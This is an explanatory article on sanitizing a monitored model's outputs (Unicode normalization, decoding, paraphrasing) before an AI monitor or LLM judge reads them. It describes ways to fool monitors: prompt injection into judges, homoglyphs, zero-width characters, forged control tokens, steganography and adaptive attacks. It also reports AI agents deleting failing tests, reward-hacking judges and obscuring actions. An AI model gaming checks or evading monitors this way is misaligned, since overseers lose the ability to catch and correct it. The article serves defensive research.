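# Sanitizing a monitored model's outputs before an AI monitor reads them

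## The monitor, the text it reads and what a transform can change

An AI monitor is a language model or trained classifier that reads what another model has written and decides whether something is wrong. Companies use monitors to moderate chatbot replies, review code that AI agents write and stop harmful actions before they take effect. Researchers also use them to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. A similar tool, the LLM judge, is a language model that grades or compares outputs, often to supply the reward for training another model. Monitors and judges are both vulnerable because the model they inspect writes the text they rely on. Misleading text can keep a monitor from catching misconduct, so some developers have a program alter the text first, a step that software engineers call sanitizing.

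A monitored model writes the raw text, x, which may be an answer, a chain of thought, code or a log of actions. A sanitizer, which can be anything from a few lines of code to a second language model, applies a transform T to produce T(x). The monitor M reads T(x) and returns a verdict, M(T(x)), which is either a flag or a score that counts as a flag above some threshold. Without the sanitizer, the verdict would be M(x). Only the monitor's copy has to change, so the raw text can stay in storage and the user may well receive it unaltered.

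Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test so that its work appears to pass, and adds a comment that describes the deletion as routine cleanup. The comment may persuade the monitor that the deletion is harmless. A sanitizer that strips comments would remove that description, and the deletion would look more suspicious without it. But in another case, a comment might be the only place where the agent admits what it is doing, and the same sanitizer would remove it.

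### How adversarial content gets into the text

Adversarial content is text in the monitored output that pushes the monitor towards a wrong verdict, whoever put it there. The definition does not require intent, because much of this text reaches the output without any intent on the monitored model's part.

An agent that browses the web or opens files copies parts of them into its own output, so the author of a hostile page can plant text on it for the monitor to read. The attacker in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) controls a pop-up and the look of certain pages, but cannot change the user's task, the agent's weights or the defense. People can also submit such text directly. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, list exam answers, source-code comments and user posts among the places where an author might hide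 instructions to an automated judge. They point out that digital signatures and encrypted channels don't prevent this, because the text does come from its authorized author.

A model rewarded by an LLM judge can also drift during training towards whatever the judge wrongly accepts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) could usually predict which of the judge's flaws a model would exploit first from how often the model already wrote the pattern that exploits it and how often the judge accepted that pattern.

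A model may also write for the monitor in pursuit of its own ends. There is little direct evidence of this from deployed systems. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists fewer than ten cases in early deployment in which the model injected a prompt into an LLM judge, and no case of strategic evasion of oversight. The ends also seem mundane. The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* includes a passage of the card that describes reckless measures to finish a difficult task and, in rare cases with earlier versions, apparent attempts to obscure them. In the discussion of *OpenAI how we monitor internal coding agents*, a participant who speaks for the monitoring team says the main misalignment the team sees is an obsession with completing the task, or seeming to. A model that tries to appear finished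 may describe its work favorably in the text the monitor reads.

### Four kinds of adversarial content

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju et al., 2026) reviewed 45 studies and sorted the attacks on judges already in use mainly into injected instructions and small changes to characters or tokens. Monitoring AI agents and their reasoning calls for two more categories, persuasion and concealment.

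Unusual characters or tokens exploit how a language model reads text. The model reads in tokens, which are chunks of a few characters each. An invisible character, a look-alike letter or an emoji in the middle of a word changes the chunks, while a human reader notices little. Stray markup can have a similar effect. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model began filling its answers with surplus brackets and HTML tags, which fooled the judge.

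Instructions addressed to the monitor tell it to do something other than its job, such as return a favorable verdict. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its own instructions and the material under review as one run of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

Persuasive framing makes bad work or bad conduct look acceptable through an innocent explanation, a confident tone or the reader's preferred vocabulary, without giving the reader orders. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimizer learned to begin every rationale with a boilerplate preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. Persuasive framing is hard to remove because honest models explain themselves too, and no surface feature distinguishes a true explanation from a convenient one.

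A model can mislead the monitor by omission, hiding a message in ordinary-looking text for another model, or for itself later in its reasoning. The classical term for this is steganography. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) define it by its effect on two readers of similar ability, a Receiver who knows the code and a Sentinel who does not. Each reader attempts a task with and without the text, and the steganographic gap is the Receiver's improvement minus the Sentinel's. If a reasoning trace raises the Receiver's pass rate on difficult software tests far more than the Sentinel's, the trace contains something that the Sentinel cannot read.

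A single text can combine several kinds of attack. Li and colleagues ran fifteen attacks on LLM judges, and the most effective one mixed special characters with injected instructions. When the judges scored translations one at a time, this attack raised the score without a matching rise in quality in 94.55% of cases.

### Families of transform

- Canonicalization maps different spellings or encodings of the same content to one standard form.
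- Rewording has a paraphraser, usually a language model, restate the text in other words while keeping its meaning.
- Re-encoding keeps the wording but changes the form in which the monitor receives it, for instance by splitting it into different tokens.
- Withholding leaves whole parts of the record, such as reasoning or code comments, out of what the monitor sees.
- Shortening cuts, splits or summarizes the text, or limits its length in advance.

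A transform tends to work on adversarial content that depends on what the transform alters. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, says canonicalization removes many instructions hidden in a document's markup, but does not stop an injection in plain language and may drop useful context if it goes too far. Rewording can remove some of what canonicalization misses. The sanitizer in *VIGIL* (2026) rewrites the descriptions of software tools as neutral statements of fact and removes commands and false urgency. A false statement of fact could presumably survive, since the sanitizer is meant to keep factual content.

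### Recall and false positives

Two rates describe how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of bad cases that it flags, so a monitor that catches 45 of 50 acts of misconduct has a recall of 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Work on LLM graders often uses "false positive" in the opposite sense. Lyu and colleagues, for example, use it for a wrong answer that the judge accepts, which for a monitor would be a missed bad case.

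Recall and the false-positive rate mean little separately, because a transform that makes all text look odd could raise recall just by making the monitor flag everything. If the monitor returns a score, a fair test resets the threshold after the transform to restore the old false-positive rate before comparing recall.

### Why only a fallible monitor can gain

No transform adds evidence. Let Y stand for the fact of the matter, misconduct or no misconduct, and let I(x; Y) be the mutual information between the raw text and Y, that is, the average amount by which reading x reduces uncertainty about Y. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, then holds for every transform:

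I(T(x); Y) ≤ I(x; Y)

In words, T(x) contains no more information about misconduct than x does. The two sides are equal when the transform loses no information about Y, as when a program decodes a reversible encoding. The inequality assumes that T works from x alone. A sanitizer that also read server logs could add evidence, but a fair comparison would then give the monitor those logs too. The sanitizer's general knowledge does not count as added evidence, because it is the same whether or not misconduct took place.

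An ideal monitor, one that draws every correct inference from what it reads, therefore never gains from a transform. Given x, it could apply T itself and then do whatever the best reader of T(x) would do, so by any measure it can perform at least as well on the raw text as on T(x).

Actual monitors fall short of this ideal, and Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) bound the shortfall in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. A practical monitor's accuracy differs from the ideal monitor's by at most √(2ε), where ε measures how far apart their predictions are on average. This distance is at most the sum of two errors. The information gap is the monitor's error in predicting the output from the reasoning, and the elicitation error is its error in judging an output even when it knows the output. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate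 for current models, and they list injected prompts and misleading rationalizations that distract the monitor among its causes. A sanitizer is meant to remove such material, but it may widen the information gap if it garbles the reasoning.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, explain how processing can help a limited reader without violating the data processing inequality. They count only the information that predictors from a restricted family V can extract, written I_V(x → Y). Their example is an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power could learn as much from it as from the plain text, but an ordinary reader gets almost nothing until someone decrypts it. Decryption raises usable information without changing mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about feature functions in general,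 which create no new information and can only make existing information more usable.

Xu and colleagues assume that a predictor can always ignore a text, which guarantees that usable information never falls below zero. This assumption does not hold for a deployed monitor under attack, because the monitor is a single fixed predictor. Adversarial content can make its predictions worse than if it had read nothing, and in that case even a crude transform may help. However, a fixed monitor may also judge sanitized text less accurately, since it may have had little training on text in the form that the sanitizer produces.

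### A break-even example

Whether a transform helps on balance depends on how common adversarial content is. In an invented example, a monitor reading raw text flags 90% of plain misconduct but only 20% of misconduct that comes with adversarial content. After the transform, it flags 80% of the plain cases, because the transform removes some evidence, and 70% of the adversarial ones. The false-positive rate stays the same.

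Let a be the share of misconduct cases that contain adversarial content. Overall recall on raw text is 0.9(1 − a) + 0.2a, or 0.9 − 0.7a. After the transform it is 0.8(1 − a) + 0.7a, or 0.8 − 0.1a. The two are equal when a = 1/6.

| Adversarial share of misconduct (invented example) | Recall on raw text | Recall after the transform |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 80% |
| 5% | 86.5% | 79.5% |
| One in six | 78.3% | 78.3% |
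| 50% | 55% | 75% |
| 100% | 20% | 70% |

The transform lowers overall recall if fewer than one in six cases are adversarial, and raises it if more are. In general, if a transform lowers recall by c points on plain cases and raises it by g points on adversarial ones, the break-even share of adversarial cases is c/(c + g), here 10/(10 + 50). A transform that loses little recall on plain cases can therefore be worth using against a rare attack.

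A transform can substantially disrupt a judge's scoring of harmless answers. Li and colleagues tested retokenization, a form of re-encoding that breaks text into different tokens, with judges of machine translation. It cut attack success by about 43 percentage points, to 16.79%, the lowest rate among eight defenses, but preserved only 29.67% of the judges' normal scoring of harmless answers.

The calculation treats the share a as fixed. That is reasonable when the adversarial content is an accident, such as a habit left over from training. But if adversarial content lowers the chance of detection from 90% to 20%, a sensible attacker who can choose the share will add it every time, not 5% of the time. The last row of the table then gives the relevant comparison, 20% detection with raw text against 70% with sanitized text, even though raw text would have done better on average over last year's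 cases.

Even the 70% may overstate how well the transform works, because it is an average over the adversarial texts the testers happened to have, and an attacker can look for ones that survive the transform. The 80% on plain misconduct has a similar problem. If the transform removes code comments, for example, the attacker can choose misconduct that only the comments would have revealed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a defense should be judged by its performance against the strongest possible attacker, one who knows the design and has ample computing power.

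### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs a fixed set of known attacks against a defense. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defense, or can at least observe how it responds, and revises the attack until it succeeds or the budget runs out.

Sanitizers often pass a static test and fail an adaptive one. A static test uses a fixed collection of attacks, most of which are texts that once fooled some undefended system. T changes these texts before the monitor reads them, so many stop working. But an attacker can treat the sanitizer and monitor together as a new monitor, M(T(·)), and search for texts that fool it, which nobody has done yet. If T changes spelling but preserves meaning, the search will move towards attacks that depend on meaning.

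Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on twelve published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). Their automated attacks repeatedly propose candidate texts, score them against the defended system, keep the promising ones and adjust the search. The original papers reported near-zero attack success for most of the twelve defenses, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Spotlighting, which marks off parts of the input so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted, is perhaps the closest of the twelve to a transform. Static attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, and the adaptive search more than 95%. On a selected subset of the scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants in a contest with over 500 entrants collectively succeeded in all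 of them.

None of the twelve defenses is a sanitizer in front of a monitor, so the numbers do not transfer directly. The most relevant results are for four detectors, which are models that read text and flag injections, much as a monitor does. Adaptive search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, and the authors observe that a detector could hardly flag them without also flagging a lot of harmless text.

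Other experiments found smaller gaps, or gaps that varied with the setup. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the best static attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average with one small model, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%, a gap of 20.1 points. With a second model the gap was 11.5 points. A study of automatic grading, *Important: You should give me full credits!* (2026), shows that a single recall figure can mislead. One guard model had a recall of 100% on short answers containing a standard attack, but 4.2% on answers containing attacks from PAIR, a method that refines its text with feedback from a target model. The guard's false-positive rate, calculated from the published precision and recall, was about 6% in both cases, so an operator could not have detected the difference from how the guard treated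 honest answers.

Some defenses do survive. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from models under nine defense configurations. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked responses before delivery, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Text cannot persuade such a filter, but the filter can only catch what code can recognize, and a known secret is much easier to recognize than deceptive reasoning or sabotage in a large program. Nasr and colleagues also stress that surviving this kind of evaluation does not prove a defense is secure, only that the evaluation failed to break it.

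How much adaptation to expect depends on where the adversarial content comes from. Someone who writes a hostile web page can try repeatedly if the product is open to the public. A model in training gets a reward for each attempt, so training it against a monitor amounts to an adaptive attack on that monitor, even if nobody intends one. In the chain-of-thought study by Anwar and colleagues, a model trained this way learned to produce genuine-looking reasoning while it exploited a flaw in its mathematics task. A deployed model that never sees the monitor's verdicts has much less information to adapt to, though its training data could include a published description of the defense.

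## Normalizing characters and decoding text before moderation

Two messages can look identical on a screen but reach a monitor as different text, because computers store text as code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters, and different code points can look the same. Canonicalization removes these differences using lookup tables and a few lines of code, without a language model. Researchers were testing it on moderation classifiers before ChatGPT appeared. In *Adversarial Text Normalization*, Bitton, Evtimov and Pavlova (2022) described a normalizer built at Meta that restored classifiers' baseline performance on character-level attacks, both in hate-speech detection and in judging whether one sentence follows from another. They thought retraining the classifier was a better remedy for attacks that change a text's meaning.

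### What a person sees and what a model reads

The Latin letter a (code point U+0061) and the Cyrillic letter а (U+0430) look alike in most fonts, but any program that compares code points will treat a word as different if one is swapped for the other. Linguists call such look-alikes homoglyphs, and they are common on social media, according to *Data interference* (2025), a study of errors in text collections.

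Zero-width characters take up no space on the page. Some mark where a line may break, and others control whether neighboring letters join. Directional characters exist because Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, and they can make text appear on screen in a different order from how it is stored.

An unexpected code point can break a familiar word into many rare tokens. Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, tested this on Laya, a small open model that reads a text and assigns a probability to each of several listed answers, much as a classifier monitor might. When they put a zero-width space after every character, a fine-tuned version of Laya missed 72% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, although the text looked the same and contained no instruction. The loss increased with the number of tokens.

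Text can also arrive encoded. Base64 represents any data using 64 plain characters, and percent-encoding replaces special characters in web addresses with codes. A monitor that can't decode such text can't judge its content, even when the model or user at the other end can read it.

Chat models can also misidentify who is speaking. Software formats the conversation with a chat template, which inserts control tokens that mark where each message begins and whether the system, the user, the assistant or a tool wrote it. Only the template is supposed to produce these tokens, but according to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), models often respond to a typed imitation as if it were real, even when the software treats it as ordinary text. If a monitored output contains an imitation, the monitor may treat the output as finished and the text that follows as a message from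 its own operator.

### One string through the pipeline

The harmless sentence "Tea & cake at noon" appears below with a zero-width space, a double-encoded ampersand, a Cyrillic а, a control token and some full-width letters, which are the wide forms of Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting. Braces mark anything that would not show up properly in print.

| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
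| Raw text | `T{zero-width space}ea %26amp; c{Cyrillic a}ke {control token} at ｎｏｏｎ` |
| Decode, first pass | `T{zero-width space}ea &amp; c{Cyrillic a}ke {control token} at ｎｏｏｎ` |
| Decode, second pass | `T{zero-width space}ea & c{Cyrillic a}ke {control token} at ｎｏｏｎ` |
| Remove invisible characters | `Tea & c{Cyrillic a}ke {control token} at ｎｏｏｎ` |
| Map look-alikes | `Tea & cake {control token} at ｎｏｏｎ` |
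| Apply NFKC | `Tea & cake {control token} at noon` |
| Strip control tokens | `Tea & cake{two spaces}at noon` |
| Collapse whitespace | `Tea & cake at noon` |

If a model outputs `%26amp;`, the sanitizer's first decoding pass turns the percent code `%26` into an ampersand, which produces the HTML code `&amp;`. The second pass turns that into a plain ampersand, and the third changes nothing, so the sanitizer stops. A single pass would have left the monitor with the HTML code. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes a scanner for shopping agents that resolves HTML codes but misses Base64 and percent-encoding. The paper notes that nested encodings call for repeated decoding, with a new scan at every level.

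Base64 is harder to recognize because ordinary words can be valid Base64. For example, "noon" decodes to three bytes of garbage. The sanitizer in *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026), which looks for personal data in web traffic, therefore decodes a string only if it fits a strict pattern and the result is mostly printable text. It also keeps the original.

The next steps remove invisible characters, which puts "Tea" back together, and use a table of look-alikes to replace the Cyrillic а with the Latin letter it imitates. Of the four standard Unicode normalization forms, NFC and NFD unify only different ways of storing the same character, such as é as one code point or as e plus an accent. NFKC and NFKD also replace variants of a character, such as full-width letters, with the basic form. In Unicode, the Cyrillic а is a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin one, so NFKC doesn't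 change it. NFKC doesn't remove the zero-width space either. Stripping the control token then leaves a double space, which the last step reduces to one.

A single pass through the steps may not be enough, because a later step can create work for an earlier one. If a zero-width space splits `%26`, the decoder misses the code, which becomes readable only after a later step removes the space. Similarly, NFKC turns a bold mathematical alpha into an ordinary Greek alpha, but only after the look-alike table has already run. The simplest fix is to repeat the whole sequence until the text stops changing, with a cap on the number of rounds.

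Designs differ in which versions of the text they pass to later checks. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) puts canonicalization first, so that every later check runs on normalized text, and puts steps that lose information last. The rule-based filter in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) decodes seven kinds of encoding, then tests every pattern against four versions of the text, including the original. Testing several versions takes little compute for a pattern matcher. For a language-model monitor, each extra version adds text to read, and including the original reintroduces the adversarial content.

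### Stripping control tokens or defusing them

A sanitizer can delete the characters of a control token, as in the example, or keep them and make sure they reach the model as ordinary text. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, converts the characters either into one reserved token, which the model learned in training to treat as a real boundary, or into several ordinary tokens that spell it out.

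In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tool results that contained planted instructions wrapped in forged control tokens, and counted how often the agents called the attacker's tool. When they had the tokenizer split the forged markers into ordinary tokens, without changing any characters, attack success fell by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four model families. On the fourth, Qwen3-8B, it fell by only 8 points, because the model still recognized the forged turn from its wording when it reasoned about the text. With the reasoning suppressed, the drop was 50 points.

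Splitting the markers loses no text, so it is attractive for a monitor that reviews code, but existing software does it incompletely. The usual tokenizer setting covers only tokens that a model's configuration file declares special. In 33 of the 67 configurations that Zhan and colleagues examined, that setting missed the markers that enclose tool output. An attacker who searched for ordinary tokens with similar learned representations also found working substitutes on three of the four model families. The experiments tested agents, but a chat model used as a monitor has the same kind of template and the same weakness.

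The sanitizer in *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, also handles plain-text imitations by labeling any line that begins with a role name as quoted content. It inserts a zero-width character before certain formatting marks to stop the text from closing a quoted block early. A later sanitizer that strips zero-width characters would undo this protection.

### Results from detectors of AI-written text

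The most detailed measurements come from programs that guess whether a person or an AI wrote a text. These detectors look for traces of authorship, not misconduct, so they are not monitors in the sense used here.

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors of AI-written text on two collections of texts. Most earlier studies had altered only the AI-written texts, but Shill and Nandi also altered the human-written ones. They set each detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag about 1% of unaltered human texts as AI-written. After zero-width characters were inserted, a detector based on how predictable the words are flagged 98.5% of the human texts. A sanitizer that removed zero-width characters, replaced look-alikes using a table of 47 pairs and applied NFKC normalization brought that rate back down to 1.0%. It restored 97% of the documents byte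 for byte. The other 3% differed because NFKC had also changed characters in the original text.

Look-alike characters were harder to reverse. Only 31% of documents were restored exactly, largely because the table lacked one Cyrillic version of the capital I, though detection still recovered to between 86% and 104% of its normal level. Unicode's own longer list, which has 1,861 mappings to basic characters, was no improvement. It caught more substitutions but also changed 15% of untouched documents, compared with 3% for the short table, and increased false accusations for four of the nine detectors. One reason is that the list maps many characters to the same letter, so a look-alike capital I becomes a lowercase l.

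The restoration figures should carry over to monitors better than the detection figures do. Whether a document is restored byte for byte depends only on the sanitizer and the text, and a monitor that gets the original back will judge it as if it had never been altered. The detection figures are less likely to carry over because the damage without a sanitizer varied greatly even among the nine detectors.

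The sanitizer undid none of the synonym swaps, because a character table cannot recover the original words. Binoculars, a leading detector, caught 74% of AI-written texts before the swaps and 30% after them.

In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether developers should also normalize a detector's training texts. They trained versions on raw and on normalized text, then tested each version on both kinds of text. The table shows the share of AI-written texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate by detectors without the handcrafted features that the researchers also tried adding.

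| Training text | Tested on raw text | Tested on normalized text |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 93.78% | 96.57% |
| Normalized | 79.48% | 94.52% |

Normalizing text at test time helped whether or not the training text had been normalized, but normalizing the training text hurt in either case. The training collection contained each article in its original form and under several attacks. Normalization turned some attacked versions into exact copies of the original, which the researchers' software then discarded as duplicates. This removed 35.4% of a sample of 1,892 texts, including examples from which the detector could have learned to resist the attacks.

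Normalizing text at test time improved detection for only two of the twelve attack types. Detection rose from 11.05% to 96.98% for look-alike characters and from 1.12% to 96.98% for zero-width spaces. The best detector was trained on raw text and read normalized text, but the mismatch did no harm in this case, probably because normalized text looks like the ordinary clean writing that was plentiful in the training collection. A paraphrase or summary may be less similar to the text a monitor was trained on.

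### Results from guard models

Guard models are classifiers that screen messages to and from a chatbot. The available tests mostly use user prompts rather than a monitored model's outputs, but guard models process both in much the same way.

Without a sanitizer, guards can fail abruptly. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of 19 encodings. When the harmful prompts were written in full-width letters, Llama Guard blocked 85 of the 100 and WildGuard blocked none. When they were written in real ciphers, neither guard blocked more than 2 in 100. The paper did not test a sanitizer, but NFKC converts full-width letters exactly, so WildGuard would have received the plain prompts. It would still have made its usual errors on plain text, including blocking 45 of the 100 harmless prompts.

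Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the guards' activations registered harm in the prompts they let through. They trained a simple classifier on the activations to tell harmful plain text from harmless, then applied it to encoded prompts. When the text contained zero-width characters, the classifier detected harm but the guard answered "safe" for at least 8 in 100 harmful prompts with Llama Guard and 7 in 100 with WildGuard. Cleaning disguised text may therefore be useful even if a guard can read it. The evidence is a correlation, though, and doesn't show that the guard could have used the information in its activations.

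*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested decoding directly. It applied ten attack methods to each of 1,879 unsafe prompts, producing 18,790 attack prompts. Llama Guard alone blocked 57.65% of these. Adding a decoding layer in front of it, which reversed Base64 and the Caesar cipher (a fixed shift of the alphabet) and translated Zulu into English, raised that rate by 18.58 percentage points. Only three of the ten methods used these disguises, so a perfect decoder could have added at most 30 points.

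Fine-tuning Llama Guard on attack prompts helped more than decoding, raising the block rate to 91.67% on its own. Adding decoding to the fine-tuned guard raised the rate to 92.09%, a gain of less than half a percentage point. Decoding may still help when the guard fails on an encoding it never saw in training, but the decoder handles only three disguises and removes only one layer, so text encoded twice comes out still encoded once. The 2,000 safe prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, so they are a poor test of how the decoder treats legitimate Base64 or text written in Zulu.

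How well a sanitizer generalizes depends on which attacks its author anticipated. Khan and P wrote one for four families of attack, including Cyrillic look-alikes and zero-width spaces, and froze its code before seeing results on any other families. They then tested it on Unicode tricks it was not built for, such as soft hyphens, Greek look-alikes and full-width letters. Under these attacks, the fine-tuned Laya lost 34.9% of its right answers without the sanitizer and 23.7% with it. Another sanitizer, written with the full list of attacks in mind, cut the loss to 1.5%. This gives some reason for optimism, because Unicode is a finite public list and a careful author can go through all its invisible characters in advance, which nobody can do with persuasive sentences.

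### When ordinary text does the misleading

Canonicalization doesn't change plain language, which can be enough to mislead a judge. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched for short strings that make an LLM judge approve a wrong answer. The judges they studied compare a solution with a reference answer and reply yes or no. Unlike the strings used in many attacks, these are text that a language model might plausibly write on its own.

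To find out why the strings worked, they discarded every string that contained a recognizable artifact, such as a control token, a role name or a word like "answer" or "yes", and tested the rest. For Omni-Judge, a judge of mathematics answers built on a Llama model, the rate of false approvals fell from 30.42% to 1.42%. For Qwen3-30B, a general-purpose model, it fell only from 98.33% to 94.50%. One everyday word, submitted in place of a solution, was wrongly approved between 50% and 87% of the time, depending on the problem set.

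This was candidate filtering, which removes attacks from the test, whereas a sanitizer has to accept every text and alter it. The filter also banned words that honest solutions contain, so nobody could deploy it as it stands. Li, Wu and Liu separately tested input sanitization on Qwen3-30B, stripping control tokens and normalizing whitespace before the judge read each text. False approvals went from 96% to 97%. They report no such test for Omni-Judge, though the filtering result makes it likely that stripping control tokens would protect that judge from most of these strings.

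These rates are a worst case because the string replaced the whole solution. When the researchers appended the strings to actual wrong solutions, the false approval rate averaged 23% for Qwen3-30B and 58.1% for Omni-Judge.

The weakness also matters in training. Li, Wu and Liu trained a small model on mathematics problems, with approval from a judge, Qwen3-30B, as the reward. They did ten runs on each of two problem sets. Without being shown any attack strings, the small model learned to exploit the judge in five runs on one set and three on the other. They counted a run as exploiting the judge if it collected at least 200 false approvals. After they fine-tuned the judge on the strings from their search, none of the 20 runs reached that number.

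The original judge gave 13,190 false approvals, 11,594 of them to empty answers. A sanitizer has nothing to clean in an empty answer, although a simple rule could reject it. A few hundred more false approvals went to answers that imitated a chat's headers or opening phrases in ordinary letters, which a filter for control tokens could easily miss.

An attack on shopping agents shows the same limit with more natural text. Louck and colleagues added a single factual claim about stock or product lineage to a product listing, and in 73.3% of tests the agents bought a more expensive item than they would otherwise have chosen. Normalization would not change the claim, because it is an ordinary sentence.

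### What canonicalization destroys

Every step in the pipeline also alters legitimate text. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner inside common verb forms and plurals to keep certain letters from connecting. Indic scripts use joiners to control how consonants combine. Many emoji are sequences held together by joiners, so removing the joiners splits a family emoji into separate people. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), a study of invisible instructions, therefore recommends removing only the specific patterns that hidden encodings use rather than whole categories of characters. That advice conflicts with the results of Khan and P, whose narrower sanitizer missed most of what it was not written to catch. A service that handles only English can remove more characters without damaging legitimate text than one that serves users in Tehran or Delhi.

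Look-alike tables have a similar problem. A table that maps Cyrillic letters to Latin ones turns normal Russian words into a mixture of two alphabets. Applying it only to words that already mix scripts avoids most of the damage, but some company names and usernames mix them on purpose. Mady and colleagues' pipeline, tested only on English, also removes combining marks, which turns "café" into "cafe" and would delete marks that Hindi spelling needs.

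NFKC can change what a text means. It turns 10² into 102, which could make a correct calculation look wrong to a monitor that reads mathematical reasoning. Code is even easier to damage. Collapsing whitespace destroys the indentation that Python uses to group lines. Decoding HTML entities can make a program that safely escapes user input look as if it doesn't, so a code reviewer might report a security hole that isn't there. A coding agent that works on chatbot software may also have good reason to write control tokens. It therefore makes sense to apply the pipeline to prose but not to code blocks, although an attacker who knows this will put the adversarial content in a code block.

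Removing directional characters gives the monitor the text in its stored order, which may differ from the order the user saw on the screen. The monitor needs the displayed order to judge what a person read, and the stored order to judge text that another program will run. In source code, a difference between the two can hide what a program does from a human reviewer, so the monitor's input should indicate any difference.

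The odd characters may themselves be the best evidence. If a model puts zero-width spaces into a few sensitive words and nowhere else, that pattern needs explaining, but the cleaned text shows no trace of it. The two guards that Zhang and colleagues tested would lose little from the cleaning, because they rarely blocked a prompt for its strange encoding alone. However, a few lines of code can count such characters and pass the number to the monitor. *enclawed*'s sanitizer keeps part of the evidence by replacing certain control characters with a visible mark instead of deleting them, and *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends logging whatever normalization drops or changes. Invisible characters can also carry a hidden message to another model, so the sanitizer in *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) removes them, though this also removes the evidence that a message was sent.

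## Rewording and re-encoding text to break attack strings

Some attacks on language models consist of ordinary letters and familiar words in a senseless order, so a character table has nothing to correct. A program writes these strings by changing a token, keeping the change if it makes the target model more likely to give the answer the attacker wants, and repeating this thousands of times. Rewording or re-encoding the text can break such a string even if the sanitizer hasn't located it.

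### Why optimized strings are brittle

The search for an attack string scores exact sequences of tokens. The string it finds works because of how a model happens to respond to those tokens in that order, and it usually means nothing to a human reader. If a sanitizer replaces a word with a synonym or splits one token into two, the model receives a sequence that the search never tried, and the effect often disappears. These changes affect an ordinary sentence less, because language models are trained on text that expresses the same thought in many wordings.

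Changing the surface of a text can also strengthen an attack. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) started with a blunt instruction that succeeded in 4% of tests on Google's Gemini 2.0. They tried random changes to its letters and kept the most effective version, which succeeded in 32%. A sanitizer doesn't search for the most effective version, so it would rarely strengthen an attack this much.

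### Paraphrasing with a second model

A paraphraser can restate a sentence it understands, but it usually drops a run of senseless tokens.

In the classic 2023 test of this defense, researchers attached optimized strings to harmful requests, had ChatGPT paraphrase the results, and sent the paraphrases to three small open chatbots. The table shows how often the chatbots complied.

| Chatbot | With attack string | With attack string, paraphrased | Harmful request alone |
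|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the strings' effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. Alpaca complied with nearly every harmful request even without the strings, so they made little difference. After paraphrasing, its compliance rate fell below its rate on the plain requests because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase and returned an apology, which Alpaca then received instead of the request.

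The defense also made the chatbots worse at ordinary tasks. Their scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions, fell by about 10%, or 15% for Guanaco. The researchers suspected that part of the loss came from ChatGPT answering some prompts instead of rewording them. They had also capped the paraphrases at 100 tokens, which may have cut detail from longer prompts.

For an adaptive test, the researchers searched for an input that would make the paraphraser itself print an attack string. They used Llama-2-7B-chat as the paraphraser and gave the search full access to its internals. The search found an input that made the paraphraser reproduce all ten tokens of the target string. This was a single demonstration, and the researchers expected the attack to be harder against a paraphraser that the attacker could not inspect.

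These experiments protected a chatbot from its users' prompts, whereas a monitor needs protection from the output of the model it monitors. Once the attack string was gone, the request was still recognizably harmful, so Vicuna's safety training led it to refuse. A monitor benefits in the same way only if the misconduct is still visible after the rewrite. If the paraphraser refuses to rewrite the text, the chatbot is still protected, but a monitor receives the refusal instead of the evidence.

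### Splitting words into different tokens

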